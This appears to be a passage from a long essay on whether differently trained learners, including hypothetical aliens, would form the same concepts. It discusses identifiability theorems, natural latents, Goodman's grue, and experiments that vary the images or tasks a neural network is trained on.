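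This works across worlds only if the tasks there require the same distinctions. A creature that can digest both colours and cares only about rolling also has four ways of sorting left, but three of them differ from those of the creature that cares only about colour. Even learners that sort berries the same way can use different features. Call a berry "matched" if it is red and round or green and long, and suppose that matched berries sting and red ones are edible. A learner with these two tasks has to keep all four kinds apart, but its two features are colour and match, so it doesn't need shape. If we write the two values of each feature as +1 and −1, then match = colour × shape and shape = colour × match, so any two of the three features determine the third. More tasks can therefore force learners to draw the same distinctions without forcing them to use the same features.

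The argument from capacity is that larger networks can come closer to the best solution, so two large networks with the same data and objective will become more alike. In Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, a narrow layer made oriented detectors appear later in the network, and widening it made them appear earlier. More capacity removes some of the differences caused by limited capacity, but not those caused by different worlds, since each learner then fits its own world more closely. On a planet without dogs, a dog detector would be no more useful to a very large network than to a small one. Greater capacity also does not determine which solution a network learns when several are equally good.

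Simplicity is the most promising of the three for aliens, because a preference for simple solutions belongs to the learner, not its data. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks have this preference and that it is stronger in larger networks. But the berry example shows that what is simple depends on the inputs. If a neuron receives colour and shape as separate inputs, it can detect shape with a single weight. It cannot detect match with one weighted sum and a threshold, so the network needs another layer. If a creature's sense organ delivers colour and match instead, detecting shape requires the extra layer.

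Huh and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, including that different senses may carry different information and that a system built for one narrow purpose need not converge with others. Their mathematical argument covers an ideal case in which every observation fully preserves the underlying event, so that one could work out the event from a picture or a description alone. The argument therefore does not cover a creature whose only sense is smell.

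### When data fix the hidden factors

The berries have only four kinds, and one might hope that richer data would reveal the right features. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that data without labels cannot do so by themselves. Suppose that d ≥ 2 independent hidden factors generate the data and that their joint density is p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)⋯p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that

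- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for all i and j, so that every new factor depends on every old one.

For an example with two factors, imagine pictures of discs that vary in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Another learner describes the same discs with

u₁ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ and u₂ = −0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂

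The second learner's factors, u₁ = 0.6 × size + 0.8 × brightness and u₂ = −0.8 × size + 0.6 × brightness, are a rotation of size and brightness. A disc with size 1 and brightness 2 has u₁ = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 and u₂ = −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4. If size and brightness are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, each new factor also has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Zero covariance means independence here because the factors jointly follow a bell curve, so u₁ and u₂ are distributed exactly as size and brightness are. The second learner can draw the same disc by first undoing the rotation (0.6 × 2.2 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 1 for size, and 0.8 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 2 for brightness). Both learners assign the same probability to every picture, so no number of pictures could favour one over the other, even though neither of the second learner's factors is size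 or brightness.

Other distributions do not help if the learner may use curved functions, because one can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the result, and then undo the stretching. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets and found that the random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method. They could not reliably pick out the good models without labels. They concluded that learning the factors without labels requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

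Identifiability theory studies which assumptions are enough to determine the hidden factors behind the data. A model is identifiable if only one set of factors fits the distribution of the data, apart from changes such as a different order or scale. Bell and Sejnowski's method from the previous section relies on two assumptions, that the data are a linear mixture of independent factors and that at most one factor follows a bell curve. If both hold, requiring independent outputs recovers the factors. Suppose two such factors, size and brightness, are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a learner tries their sum and difference instead. When the sum is 2, its greatest value, both factors must be 1, so the difference must be 0. When the sum is 0, the difference can be anything from −2 to 2. The sum and difference are therefore not independent, so the learner can reject this pair.

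*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) restored uniqueness for curved mixtures by using an additional observed variable, such as the time, that changes the distributions of the factors in sufficiently varied ways. Suppose that at night the variance of the discs' brightness rises to 4 while that of their size stays at 1. The covariance of the rotated factors u₁ and u₂ is then −0.48 × 1 + 0.48 × 4 = 1.44, so they are correlated at night although they are independent by day. Size and brightness remain independent at both times, so a learner that looks for factors with this property will settle on them. An alien would need a similar source of variation. If its planet always turned the same face to its star, there would be no nights, but seasons or weather might serve instead.

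Labels can also help. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2025) proved in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* that ordinary training on classification recovers the hidden factors up to a linear transformation, provided that each class forms a cluster in the space of factors and the classes differ in enough directions. Under these assumptions, two learners with quite different labels could recover the same factors, and a linear probe could read one learner's factors out of the other. But a rotation is a linear transformation, so the result does not determine whether a learner recovers size and brightness or u₁ and u₂. It also does not cover a factor that makes no difference to any of the classes.

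These theorems describe learners that match the distribution perfectly, which real learners never do. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a family of models that includes common language models and image classifiers. They proved that two such models can make almost the same predictions, by the usual measure of distance between distributions, and still have dissimilar representations. Their experiments with small photographs showed the same effect. They also defined a stricter distance for which closeness does guarantee similar representations, and in synthetic experiments wider networks were closer by this measure. This gives some support to the argument from capacity, though only for learners trained on the same data.

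### Natural latents

The rotated discs leave two learners with different hidden variables and no way to choose between them. Another approach is to ask which hidden variables any two learners could translate, whatever else their models contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, answer this question for two agents who observe the same things and agree on how probable every observation is. They call a hidden variable, or latent, natural if it meets two conditions. For observations X₁ and X₂ and a latent Λ, these are

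Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) and Λ = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. Someone picks a coin and tosses it 2,000 times, and X₁ and X₂ are the results of the first and second thousand tosses. Many heads in the first run make many heads in the second more likely, so the two runs are dependent. But once the bias is known, the first run gives no further information about the second, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

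It also comes very close to satisfying redundancy. A simple rule is to guess 0.6 if more than half of the tosses in a run are heads, and 0.4 otherwise. With ten tosses this rule is wrong about 27% of the time, with 100 tosses about 2%, and with 1,000 tosses less than once in a billion. Either long run therefore reveals the bias. Some other hidden variables that an agent might use pass only one of the two tests:

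| Hidden variable | Are the runs independent once it is known? | Does each run reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bias, 0.4 or 0.6 | Yes | Almost always |
| The odds of heads, 2 to 3 or 3 to 2 | Yes | Almost always |
| The bias together with the result of the first toss | Yes | No, as the second run leaves the first toss open |
| A constant, the same for every coin | No | Yes |

By the theorem, if one agent's latent Λ_A satisfies mediation and another agent's latent Λ_B satisfies redundancy, then Λ_B is a function of Λ_A. To prove this, suppose Λ_A did not determine Λ_B. Λ_B can be worked out from either run, so the first run would settle its value and thereby give information about the second run. This contradicts mediation, which requires that the first run give no information about the second once Λ_A is known. In the table, the bias together with the first toss determines the bias, but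 the bias does not determine the first toss. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, as with the bias and the odds.

Real observations satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Let H(Λ_B | Λ_A) stand for the uncertainty about Λ_B that remains once Λ_A is known, and let I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_A) stand for the information that the runs still carry about each other. Then

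H(Λ_B | Λ_A) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_A) + H(Λ_B | X₁) + H(Λ_B | X₂)

If all three terms on the right are small, little can be lost in translation. Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation without further assumptions about the agents.

The same reasoning applies to Keaton's planet. The photons from a steady lamp arrive at random moments, but at a fixed average rate. Two long counts are independent given that rate, and each gives a fairly precise estimate of it. The inhabitants see only jumps and we see a steady glow, but both could have a concept of brightness if they keep count over long enough periods.

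The theorem assumes that the agents agree about the same observables, which is a demanding condition for aliens. Suppose one creature sees heads and tails, while another can sense only whether each toss matches the one before. For a coin with bias 0.6, two successive tosses match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and for a coin with bias 0.4 the probability is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Longer sequences of matches cannot distinguish the coins either, because exchanging heads and tails leaves every match unchanged. The second creature could predict matches as well as anyone could without ever having a use for the first creature's concept of bias. The theorem does not apply to these two creatures, because they make predictions about different things.

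How the agents divide up their observations also matters. If X₁ and X₂ are single tosses, neither reveals the bias, so the bias is no longer a natural latent. An agent that always starts afresh after two tosses would have no reason to share the concept of bias.

Wentworth had earlier proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, a broader claim with three parts: most physical systems affect distant things only through a small summary of their details, a wide variety of learners will come to use the same summaries, and these summaries are largely the concepts people use every day. The theorem makes the second part more plausible where natural latents exist and learners observe the same things. It doesn't settle the empirical questions of how much of the world has natural latents, or whether a dog or a promise comes as close to being one as a coin's bias does.

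### Grue and natural kinds

Agreement on predictions guarantees at best a translation between two sets of concepts. It does not make either set the right one, as Nelson Goodman's "grue" example shows. *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman, 1955) defines "grue" as applying to things examined before a certain time t if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Suppose t is next New Year's Day. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds first examined next year.

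Whether a definition has to mention a time depends on which words you start with. Grue can seem artificial because we define it by mentioning a time. But let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and would make the same complaint about our word. Green and blue correspond to the colours in the berry example, before and after t to the shapes, and grue to the matched kinds, and in both cases any two of the three determine the third.

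Observing emeralds next year would refute one of the two laws about them, but it would not refute either set of concepts. A grue speaker who expects emeralds to be grue up to t and bleen afterwards makes the same predictions as a person who expects them to be green. As long as both know the date, they can translate perfectly between their languages. They differ in what they see as staying the same, and so in which regularities they would naturally extend to new cases.

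Goodman's own answer was that people extend the predicates they have successfully extended before. "Green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has none. This describes human practice well, but it can't show that aliens would share our concepts, because they would have their own record.

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, instead gave a biological explanation: people are born with a sense of which things are similar, and natural selection has favoured those whose sense of similarity led to good predictions. This is a reason to expect aliens to avoid grue, since they too must have evolved. However, selection can favour only concepts that were useful in the environment where a species evolved. Quine observed that colour dominates our innate sense of similarity but counts for little in fundamental physics, and that science gradually replaces inherited groupings with better ones.

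Philosophers disagree about whether there is a single best way to group things. *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) treats a natural kind as a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together. Shared ancestry and interbreeding, for example, keep the features of a species together. An alien biologist who wanted to predict the features of animals would have good reason to pick out the same clusters. But Boyd ties kinds to the needs of particular disciplines, so an alien without a comparable discipline might overlook them. *Natural Kinds and Biological Taxa* (Dupré, 1981) argues that there are many equally legitimate ways to classify the same organisms. Botanists of the time placed garlic and onions in the lily family, but cooks and florists would not group them with lilies. Each classification follows real similarities, and which one is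 useful depends on what one wants to do with the plants.

The most common reply to Goodman is that learners should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Minsky made a version of this argument when he asked whether the colour one person calls green might be blue to another. He thought that one of two outwardly indistinguishable meanings would probably be vastly more complicated than the other, so both people would build the simpler one. But the standard measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the choice of computer. It is the length K_U(x) of the shortest program that produces x on a given universal computer U. In a programming language with commands for green and blue, a program for grue has to test the date and use both colours, so it is longer than the program for green. The order is reversed in a language with commands for grue and bleen.

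A theorem limits the damage. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. If it is 100 bits, it hardly matters when one hypothesis takes a million bits more than another. But green and grue differ by only a single test of the date, so the choice of language can determine which has the shorter description. Given enough data from any process that a computer could simulate, learners who start with different languages will eventually make nearly the same predictions. The theorem does not guarantee that they will express those predictions in the same concepts. Minsky's survey of Turing machines also depends on the choice of language, because a different format for the rules would have put the machines in a different order.

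Physics may provide a reason to prefer green to grue that logic does not. One can build a detector for green from a pigment that absorbs certain wavelengths of light, but a detector for grue made from the same materials also needs a second pigment and a clock that switches between the two at t. Goodman's symmetry therefore holds for the definitions of green and grue, but not for the parts their detectors require. An alien's body obeys the same physics as ours, so if Minsky is right that all problem-solvers must use their resources sparingly, the alien will have a reason to prefer green whatever its language. This seems to be the best reply to Goodman, but it works only where one concept clearly requires more machinery than another. It rules out grue without fixing the boundaries of green, since an alien's pigments might absorb other wavelengths and group emeralds with some things that we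 call blue. It also does not favour three signs over four, or one definition of mass over the other.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that a system that already recognises dogs or chairs reliably is unlikely to move to stranger concepts of them as it improves, because there may be no better way to recognise such things than by the features people use. It expects more divergence in physics and mathematics, where people have replaced their own concepts repeatedly since the ancient Greeks. Researchers can test this expectation to some extent on networks that learn to predict orbits. The essay's last group consists of concepts that exist for a particular purpose, such as the pawn in chess. A pawn can be a piece of wood or a mark on a screen, and the rules that the players follow make it a pawn. However closely an alien examined the wood, it would have no reason to form the concept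 unless it also knew the game.

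## Experiments that change a network's images or its task

Nobody could form the concept of a pawn without knowing chess, but we can't work out by argument alone how many other concepts depend on a learner's world or task in this way. Researchers can test this by training the same neural network architecture several times, changing only the images or only the task, and comparing what the networks learn.

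### Copying layers from one network to another

Networks trained on photographs almost always develop first-layer detectors for edges and blobs of colour. As Yosinski, Clune and colleagues noted in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), this is so common that researchers who find anything else suspect a badly chosen setting or a software bug. Each neuron in the last layer stands for one of the classes the network has to name, so it must depend on the task. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to know where between these two layers the features stop being general.

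They used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They divided the classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of network A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch on B. If the new network classifies B's photographs as well as network B does, the copied features are general enough for B.

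A loss of accuracy can have two causes. The copied features may be too specific to A, but neurons in neighbouring layers also adapt to each other during training, and new upper layers may not manage to relearn this cooperation. To measure the loss of cooperation on its own, Yosinski and colleagues also copied layers from network B into a new network and trained the rest on B again. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that network B gets 62% of its photographs right, the copy from B to B gets 58%, and the copy from A to B gets 55%. Four of the seven lost points then come from lost cooperation, and only three from features that are too specific. The actual results were as follows:

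| Number of layers copied from A | Loss of accuracy on B | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Almost none | – |
| 3 | Slight | Lost cooperation |
| 4 or 5 | Larger | Lost cooperation |
| 6 or 7 | Larger | Features too specific to A |

Random halves of ImageNet are very similar. For example, the collection has 13 classes from the cat family, so each half contains about six or seven. Yosinski and colleagues therefore also split it into 551 classes of man-made things and 449 classes of natural things. When they copied all seven layers from a network trained on one half to a network for the other, accuracy fell by 8% with the random halves and by 25% with the man-made and natural halves. Even features copied between man-made and natural things worked better than random ones. With three or more layers of random weights, accuracy was close to chance, although they thought that other settings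 might improve this.

The man-made and natural halves still overlap. For example, a photograph labelled as a dog may also show a sofa. The experiment also measures whether features are useful for another task, rather than whether another network would learn them. In the berry example, two learners could do the same tasks with different features.

Another result suggests that a learner's history matters. When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers continue to learn on B, the new networks were 1.6% more accurate on average than networks trained only on B. Copying from B to B did not produce this gain, so longer training can't explain it. The networks still benefited from the photographs in A after 450,000 further training steps.

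Features can also transfer well in one direction and poorly in the other. Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018), in *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks*, copied layers between networks trained on small photographs of objects and a network trained on pictures of house numbers. The features learned from objects transferred better, although the house-number network had about 13 times as many training images. If the same holds for aliens, features learned in a varied world might transfer better to a plainer one than the reverse. They also copied layers between a network that recognised speech sounds and one that recognised emotions in speech. Early layers again transferred better than late ones, so this pattern extends beyond vision.

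These studies measured accuracy, whereas Olah compared the features themselves in networks trained on places and networks trained on objects. He told 80,000 Hours that the places networks have neurons in their late layers for visual perspective, such as the angle from which the camera sees a building. The object networks lack these neurons but have many features for dogs and cats that the places networks lack. This fits the simple view that early features are general and late ones depend on the world. However, it is a remark in an interview, without counts, and the networks differed in their task as well as their images, since one kind named scenes and the other named objects.

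### Filters that recur at every depth

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and the weights in each layer have a spatial part and a channel part. The car neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to windows above and wheels below. The channel part determines how the layer combines earlier detectors, such as those for windows and wheels, and the spatial part covers their positions. Guth and Ménard (2024) examined the two parts separately in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*.

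Guth and Ménard first computed the principal components of the spatial filters in each layer of the VGG-11 network. The same small set of patterns appeared in every layer from the second onwards. It also appeared for filters of three different sizes and for three collections of photographs. Even when they gave the photographs random labels, the network learned a slightly distorted version of the same set. When they fixed the filters to five of these patterns and their negatives and trained only the channel weights, the network kept most of its accuracy.

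Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"*, report a similar result for ConvNeXt, a design that handles space and channels in separate steps. They grouped its learned filters into eight clusters and described them mathematically in terms of smoothing the image and taking differences between neighbouring points. A reduced version of the network that used only these eight idealised filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one that learned its own.

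Part of the agreement between Guth and Ménard's filters may depend little on what the photographs show. They found that layers differ mainly in their eigenvalues, while the eigenvectors stay nearly the same. Similarly, the eigenvectors for the ring of four pixels are the same waves for any covariances that do not vary with position. Guth and Ménard mention theories that derive properties of the weights from symmetry, including Marchetti and colleagues' theorem about harmonics. Symmetry is a less likely explanation for Kiasari and colleagues' result, because it concerns whole filters and their effect on accuracy, but those filters came from a single type of architecture.

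The channel part is harder to compare because the neurons of two networks have no common order. Guth and Ménard rotated one network's activations to match the other's as closely as possible, then compared the weights that take these activations as inputs. On their scale, 0 is the similarity expected after a random rotation, and 1 is the most they could expect from two networks with the same underlying statistics. Networks trained on different sets of photographs, including ImageNet subsets with no classes in common, had similar channel weights over a range of layers, though the similarity faded gradually towards the output.

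Changing the task had a greater effect than changing the photographs. A network trained with random labels has to memorise which label goes with which photograph. Its channel weights had a similarity of only about 0.2 to those of a network trained on the same photographs with their true labels. But two networks trained with different random labels resembled each other closely up to the fifth layer. Networks thus seem to learn a typical solution for memorising, different from the one for recognising objects.

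These results are compatible with those of Yosinski and colleagues, but they show that the division into general early layers and specific late layers is too coarse. The locations a neuron takes its inputs from may be general at every depth, while the way it combines those inputs becomes more specific. For example, a filter that compares left with right can compare fur with grass in one network and a nucleus with the rest of a cell in another. Some late features are also shared between models, since *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that people more often judge a dimension to be about meaning when more models share it.

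### Everyday, satellite and cell images

All the photographs in these experiments show the world roughly as a person would see it. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) changed the images much more in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained three copies of a vision transformer from the DINOv3 family from scratch, each on 10 million images. The first learned from everyday images taken from Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, the second from satellite photographs, and the third from fluorescence microscope images of cells. The architecture and the length of training were the same for all three. The training method uses no labels, so the networks did not receive people's categories.

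This is the closest test so far of Wiblin's question about a model trained by aliens, because the kind of network stays the same while the world shown in its images changes. The cell images also change the type of sensory input somewhat, since their channels show structures such as the nucleus or the mitochondria instead of red, green and blue light.

To compare the networks with human brains, Raugel and colleagues showed each network the photographs that eight people had viewed in an fMRI scanner, which records where in the brain activity occurs. For each point in the brain, they found the weighted sum of the network's activations that best predicted the response, which is in effect a linear probe. They then measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses on photographs not used to find the weights. Two further scores measured whether the order of the network's layers matches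 the order of the brain's areas and the timing of the brain's responses. For the timing, they used magnetic recordings of brain activity in four other people.

Training improved all three scores for all three kinds of image. Raugel and colleagues conclude that the networks learned some visual features common to all three. But the network trained on everyday images ended with significantly higher scores than the others. It better predicted responses in the primary visual cortex, where cells respond to edges, and in a region of the prefrontal cortex, far from the visual areas.

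The three networks did not do equally well in the primary visual cortex, as they should have if low-level features were fully general and only high-level ones depended on the world. One possible reason is that edges in satellite or cell images differ in their typical length, sharpness or direction, so the networks may have learned edge detectors that differ in detail. The test may also have favoured the everyday network, since all the test images were everyday photographs. Raugel and colleagues point out that human brains, too, have no practice with satellite or cell images. A network trained on cells might represent photographs of cells much as a biologist's brain does, but this experiment could not detect that.

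It is also unclear how well such scores measure early features. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) compared convolutional networks with recordings from macaques and found that an untrained network best matched the primary visual cortex. They attribute this to the architecture, which already imposes much of the structure of early vision. Their networks and similarity measure differ from those of Raugel and colleagues, but their result shows that a network can score well in this area without learning any edge detectors.

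Networks and brains could also differ considerably despite these scores. Raugel and colleagues' largest model learned from 1.7 billion everyday images. At the best-predicted point in the brain, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.45 with the responses, so they accounted for about a fifth of the variation. The average correlation over all points was 0.09, up from 0.03 before training. Noise in the recordings explains some of the difference from a perfect score, but a network could still have many features that no brain has, or lack many that brains have, without much effect on its score.

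The same study gives some support to the argument that learners become more alike as their capacity grows. Among networks trained on everyday images, the average correlation with the brain rose from 0.096 for a model with 21 million weights to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. The gain was greatest in higher-level areas of the brain, and similarity to these areas also took longest to develop during training. But these networks all learned from the same kind of images, and Raugel and colleagues did not test whether larger networks trained on satellite or cell images would become more or less similar to the one trained on everyday images.

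### Noise, fractals and a sense of number

Researchers have also trained networks on images that show no real things, mostly to avoid the costs, biases and privacy problems of photographs. In *Pre-training without Natural Images*, Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021) generated fractals (patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales) and their labels. Networks trained first on these fractals and then on photographs were in some cases more accurate than networks trained first on ImageNet or on photographs of places. Kataoka and colleagues chose fractals because fractals follow a law found in nature, so these images are not entirely alien.

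Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, trained networks on images generated by simple random processes. They found that the images must be diverse and share certain structural properties with photographs, but can otherwise be far from realistic. In *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning* (2022), Baradad, Chen and colleagues generated images with a large collection of small graphics programs called shaders. Networks trained on these images did better than earlier networks that had seen no real images. They were also competitive with networks trained on photographs, especially on specialised images that look unlike everyday scenes. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) starts training vision transformers on non-visual data, which complements photographs rather than replacing them.

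These studies mainly measured the networks' accuracy on later tasks. Like the experiments with copied layers, they show that features learned in one world can be useful in another, but not that the features are the same. Kataoka and colleagues in fact report that their networks' layers look distinctive when visualised.

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how training on natural images affects the way networks represent two abstract quantities, the number of dots in a picture and the proportion that are white. The pictures contained up to 30 black and white dots. AlexNet, an early image classifier, was sensitive to number even before training, when its weights were random. From its activations, a linear classifier could pick the picture with more dots 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.4% after training on ImageNet.

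Training made a greater difference when the quantities conflicted. For example, three white dots out of four is a higher proportion than five out of ten, but a smaller number. In picking the higher proportion in such cases, the classifier was right 49.9% of the time with the untrained network, which is no better than chance, and 60.6% of the time with the trained one.

Cho and colleagues explain this by the angle between the directions in which the two quantities change a network's activations. Suppose that adding dots changes the activations of two neurons by (1, 0), and that raising the proportion of white dots changes them by (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart. The first activation minus the second depends only on number, so a linear probe can still read number out. But removing the proportion direction from the activations also removes part of the number information. If the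 directions were 90 degrees apart, removing the proportion direction would leave the number information intact. When Cho and colleagues increased the angle in trained networks, removing one quantity did less damage to the other, and the accuracy of reading them out hardly changed.

Training on ImageNet increased this angle in all 12 architectures tested and reduced the overlap between the networks' responses to different dot pictures. To test whether this requires photographs, Cho and colleagues trained AlexNet without labels on four sets of artificial images, each as large as ImageNet. Number and proportion were least separate after training on pure noise, and increasingly separate after training on striped gratings, images that imitate the frequencies and colours of photographs, and images generated by shaders. Training on the shader images even separated number and proportion more than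 training on real photographs without labels. Training on real photographs with shuffled labels left the two quantities less separate than in an untrained network.

Rich visual structure therefore seems to matter more here than whether an image comes from nature. With both Guth and Ménard's random labels and the shuffled labels, changing the task changed what a network learned from unchanged photographs. Networks can separate number from proportion without training on images of the natural world, which gives modest support to Minsky's expectation that different learners will all arrive at the concept of number.

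The support is limited because Cho and colleagues chose the two quantities in advance, and reading them out does not show that the network uses them. The angle and the overlap do not explain every result either. When proportion and white-dot count conflicted, the network trained on noise was right more often than the network trained on ImageNet (in 72.5% of conflicts), but it was right less often across all cases (56.4% compared with 75.2%). Cho and colleagues could not explain this exception.

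### Several tasks in the same world

To isolate the effect of the task, researchers have to keep the world fixed. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, did this with a world that consists only of the positions of 5,075 real cities. Park trained transformers to answer seven kinds of question about the cities, such as how far apart two cities are, what angle three cities form, or whether two lines between cities cross. Park identified each city by a code number and never gave the networks its coordinates.

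A single task may require only some of the facts about such a world. Suppose three cities lie at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The distances between them are 3, 4 and 5, and the area of their triangle is 6. If we move the second city to (−3, 0), all these values stay the same. A learner could therefore predict every distance and area correctly from a mirror image of the true map, but it would get some compass directions wrong.

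Park found larger differences than this between networks that each learned a single task. The cities formed thread-like structures in the network that learned distances, a surface in the one that learned angles, and separate clusters in the one that learned compass directions. A linear probe could still read the coordinates out of most of these networks. Park compared the networks using a measure of representational similarity that is 1 for perfect agreement and ignores rotations and mirror images. Agreement was low between networks trained on different single tasks, and it varied a good deal even between networks trained on the same task from different random starting points.

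The similarity score rose to about 0.85 in the later layers when each network learned two or three tasks, even when the networks being compared had no task in common. Training on several tasks also reduced the differences caused by random starting points. Networks trained on one task performed about as well on it as the others did, except on the task with crossing lines, which a network could learn only together with another task. Poor learning therefore does not explain why the single-task networks differed. Network size can distort such scores, but Park used the same architecture throughout.

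This is good evidence for Huh and colleagues' argument that more tasks leave fewer representations to choose from. But it comes only from a world where two coordinates per city determine every answer, so a map serves all seven tasks. In a world with more to represent, two creatures might each have many tasks and still need different information.

Park also tested whether a network can reuse its map for new places. After training a network on all seven tasks, Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and taught the network about them through one task at a time. Knowledge of the new cities learned from angles carried over to the other tasks to a considerable extent, but knowledge learned from distances helped only with distances. A network may therefore have a map that looks like a concept of place and still fail to reuse it for new places.

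Mehta and Bonner varied the number of distinctions a task requires, rather than the number of tasks, by training networks to sort ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 classes instead of 1,000. They made the classes by splitting the photographs in half along each of the leading principal components of an existing network's activations. Three splits give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes, so a label carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for a label with 1,000 equally common values.

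Networks trained on only eight classes matched the higher visual areas of humans and macaques at least as well as networks trained on 1,000 classes. They also matched human judgments of similarity more closely than any other model Mehta and Bonner tested, including CLIP and a DINOv3 model. The judgments came from about 12,000 people, who looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. A plausible reason is that people pay little attention to some of the differences that ImageNet's labels emphasise, such as those between similar breeds of dog.

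If eight classes are enough, the labels alone cannot explain why these networks resemble brains, because countless representations would separate eight groups of photographs. The rest of the explanation must lie in the images and the network's architecture and training. But the choice of classes still matters. When Mehta and Bonner derived the classes from the photographs' pixels, which grouped the photographs by properties such as brightness and contrast, the trained networks matched higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did.

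Three bits per image may also contain more human influence than they appear to. In the main experiments, the classes came from CLIP, trained on human captions, and AlexNet, trained on human labels. The principal components of both networks probably reflect distinctions that people care about. Mehta and Bonner got similar results with classes they defined by hand and with categories from WordNet, an English dictionary database, but people drew those distinctions too. Classes from a DINOv3 model are a better control because it learned without labels, though it still learned from photographs that people chose to take.

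CLIP was an early sign of how much the task might matter. Olah and his colleagues found that its early layers resemble those of other image networks, but its late layers contain neurons they call multimodal. One responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Another responds to alarm clocks, early times of day and pancakes. Olah compared such neurons with cells in the human brain that respond to pictures of a particular actress and to her name.

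He did not think each of these neurons stands for a word in the captions. CLIP has neurons for regions of the world, and he thought this was because a photograph's setting affects what people write about it. Maple syrup, for instance, is more likely to come up in a caption if the photograph was taken in Canada. If he is right, such a neuron reflects how people write captions as much as what photographs show. An alien version of CLIP might also have a neuron for mornings, if its planet has them, but that neuron probably wouldn't respond to pancakes. CLIP is weaker evidence about tasks than Park's experiment because its training images were different too.

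### Choices that people made

All these experiments vary the world or the task within limits that people set, including the choice of architectures. Cho and colleagues tested 12 architectures, but engineers developed most of them to work well on photographs. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same filters at every position, which suits a world where similar things can appear anywhere in a picture. Our world has therefore influenced such a network before its training begins. If networks with these designs learn similar features from satellite images, fractals and photographs, similarities between the designs may be part of the reason.

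People also prepared the images so that humans could interpret them. Biologists stain cells with fluorescent dyes to make structures such as the nucleus stand out, and engineers build satellite cameras to take sharp pictures. Both practices produce the clear boundaries from which networks learn edge detectors. A creature that lived among cells without dyes or microscopes would receive different data. Even the most artificial images do not come from a random sample of possible worlds, since researchers wrote the programs that generate them and kept the ones that helped networks perform vision tasks.

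Another problem is that the networks were scored against human and macaque brains, so a low score for the cell network shows only that it differs from brains that developed among everyday scenes. It does not show that the network learned worse or fewer features. The scores also do not determine how similar two networks are to each other. If two networks' predictions each have a correlation of 0.45 with the responses of the same point in the brain, the correlation between those predictions can be anywhere from about −0.6 to 1. Raugel and colleagues did not report comparisons between the satellite and cell networks. Comparing them directly, feature by feature, would come closer to answering Wiblin's question.

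Such a comparison would still depend on what people decide to look for. Under a linear probe for coordinates, most of Park's networks appeared to contain much the same map, but their representations were very different in other directions, which the probe does not measure. A probe for number or a search for dog detectors has the same limitation. A network trained on cells could depend heavily on a feature that no researcher has thought to test for.

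## Features that networks use and people do not

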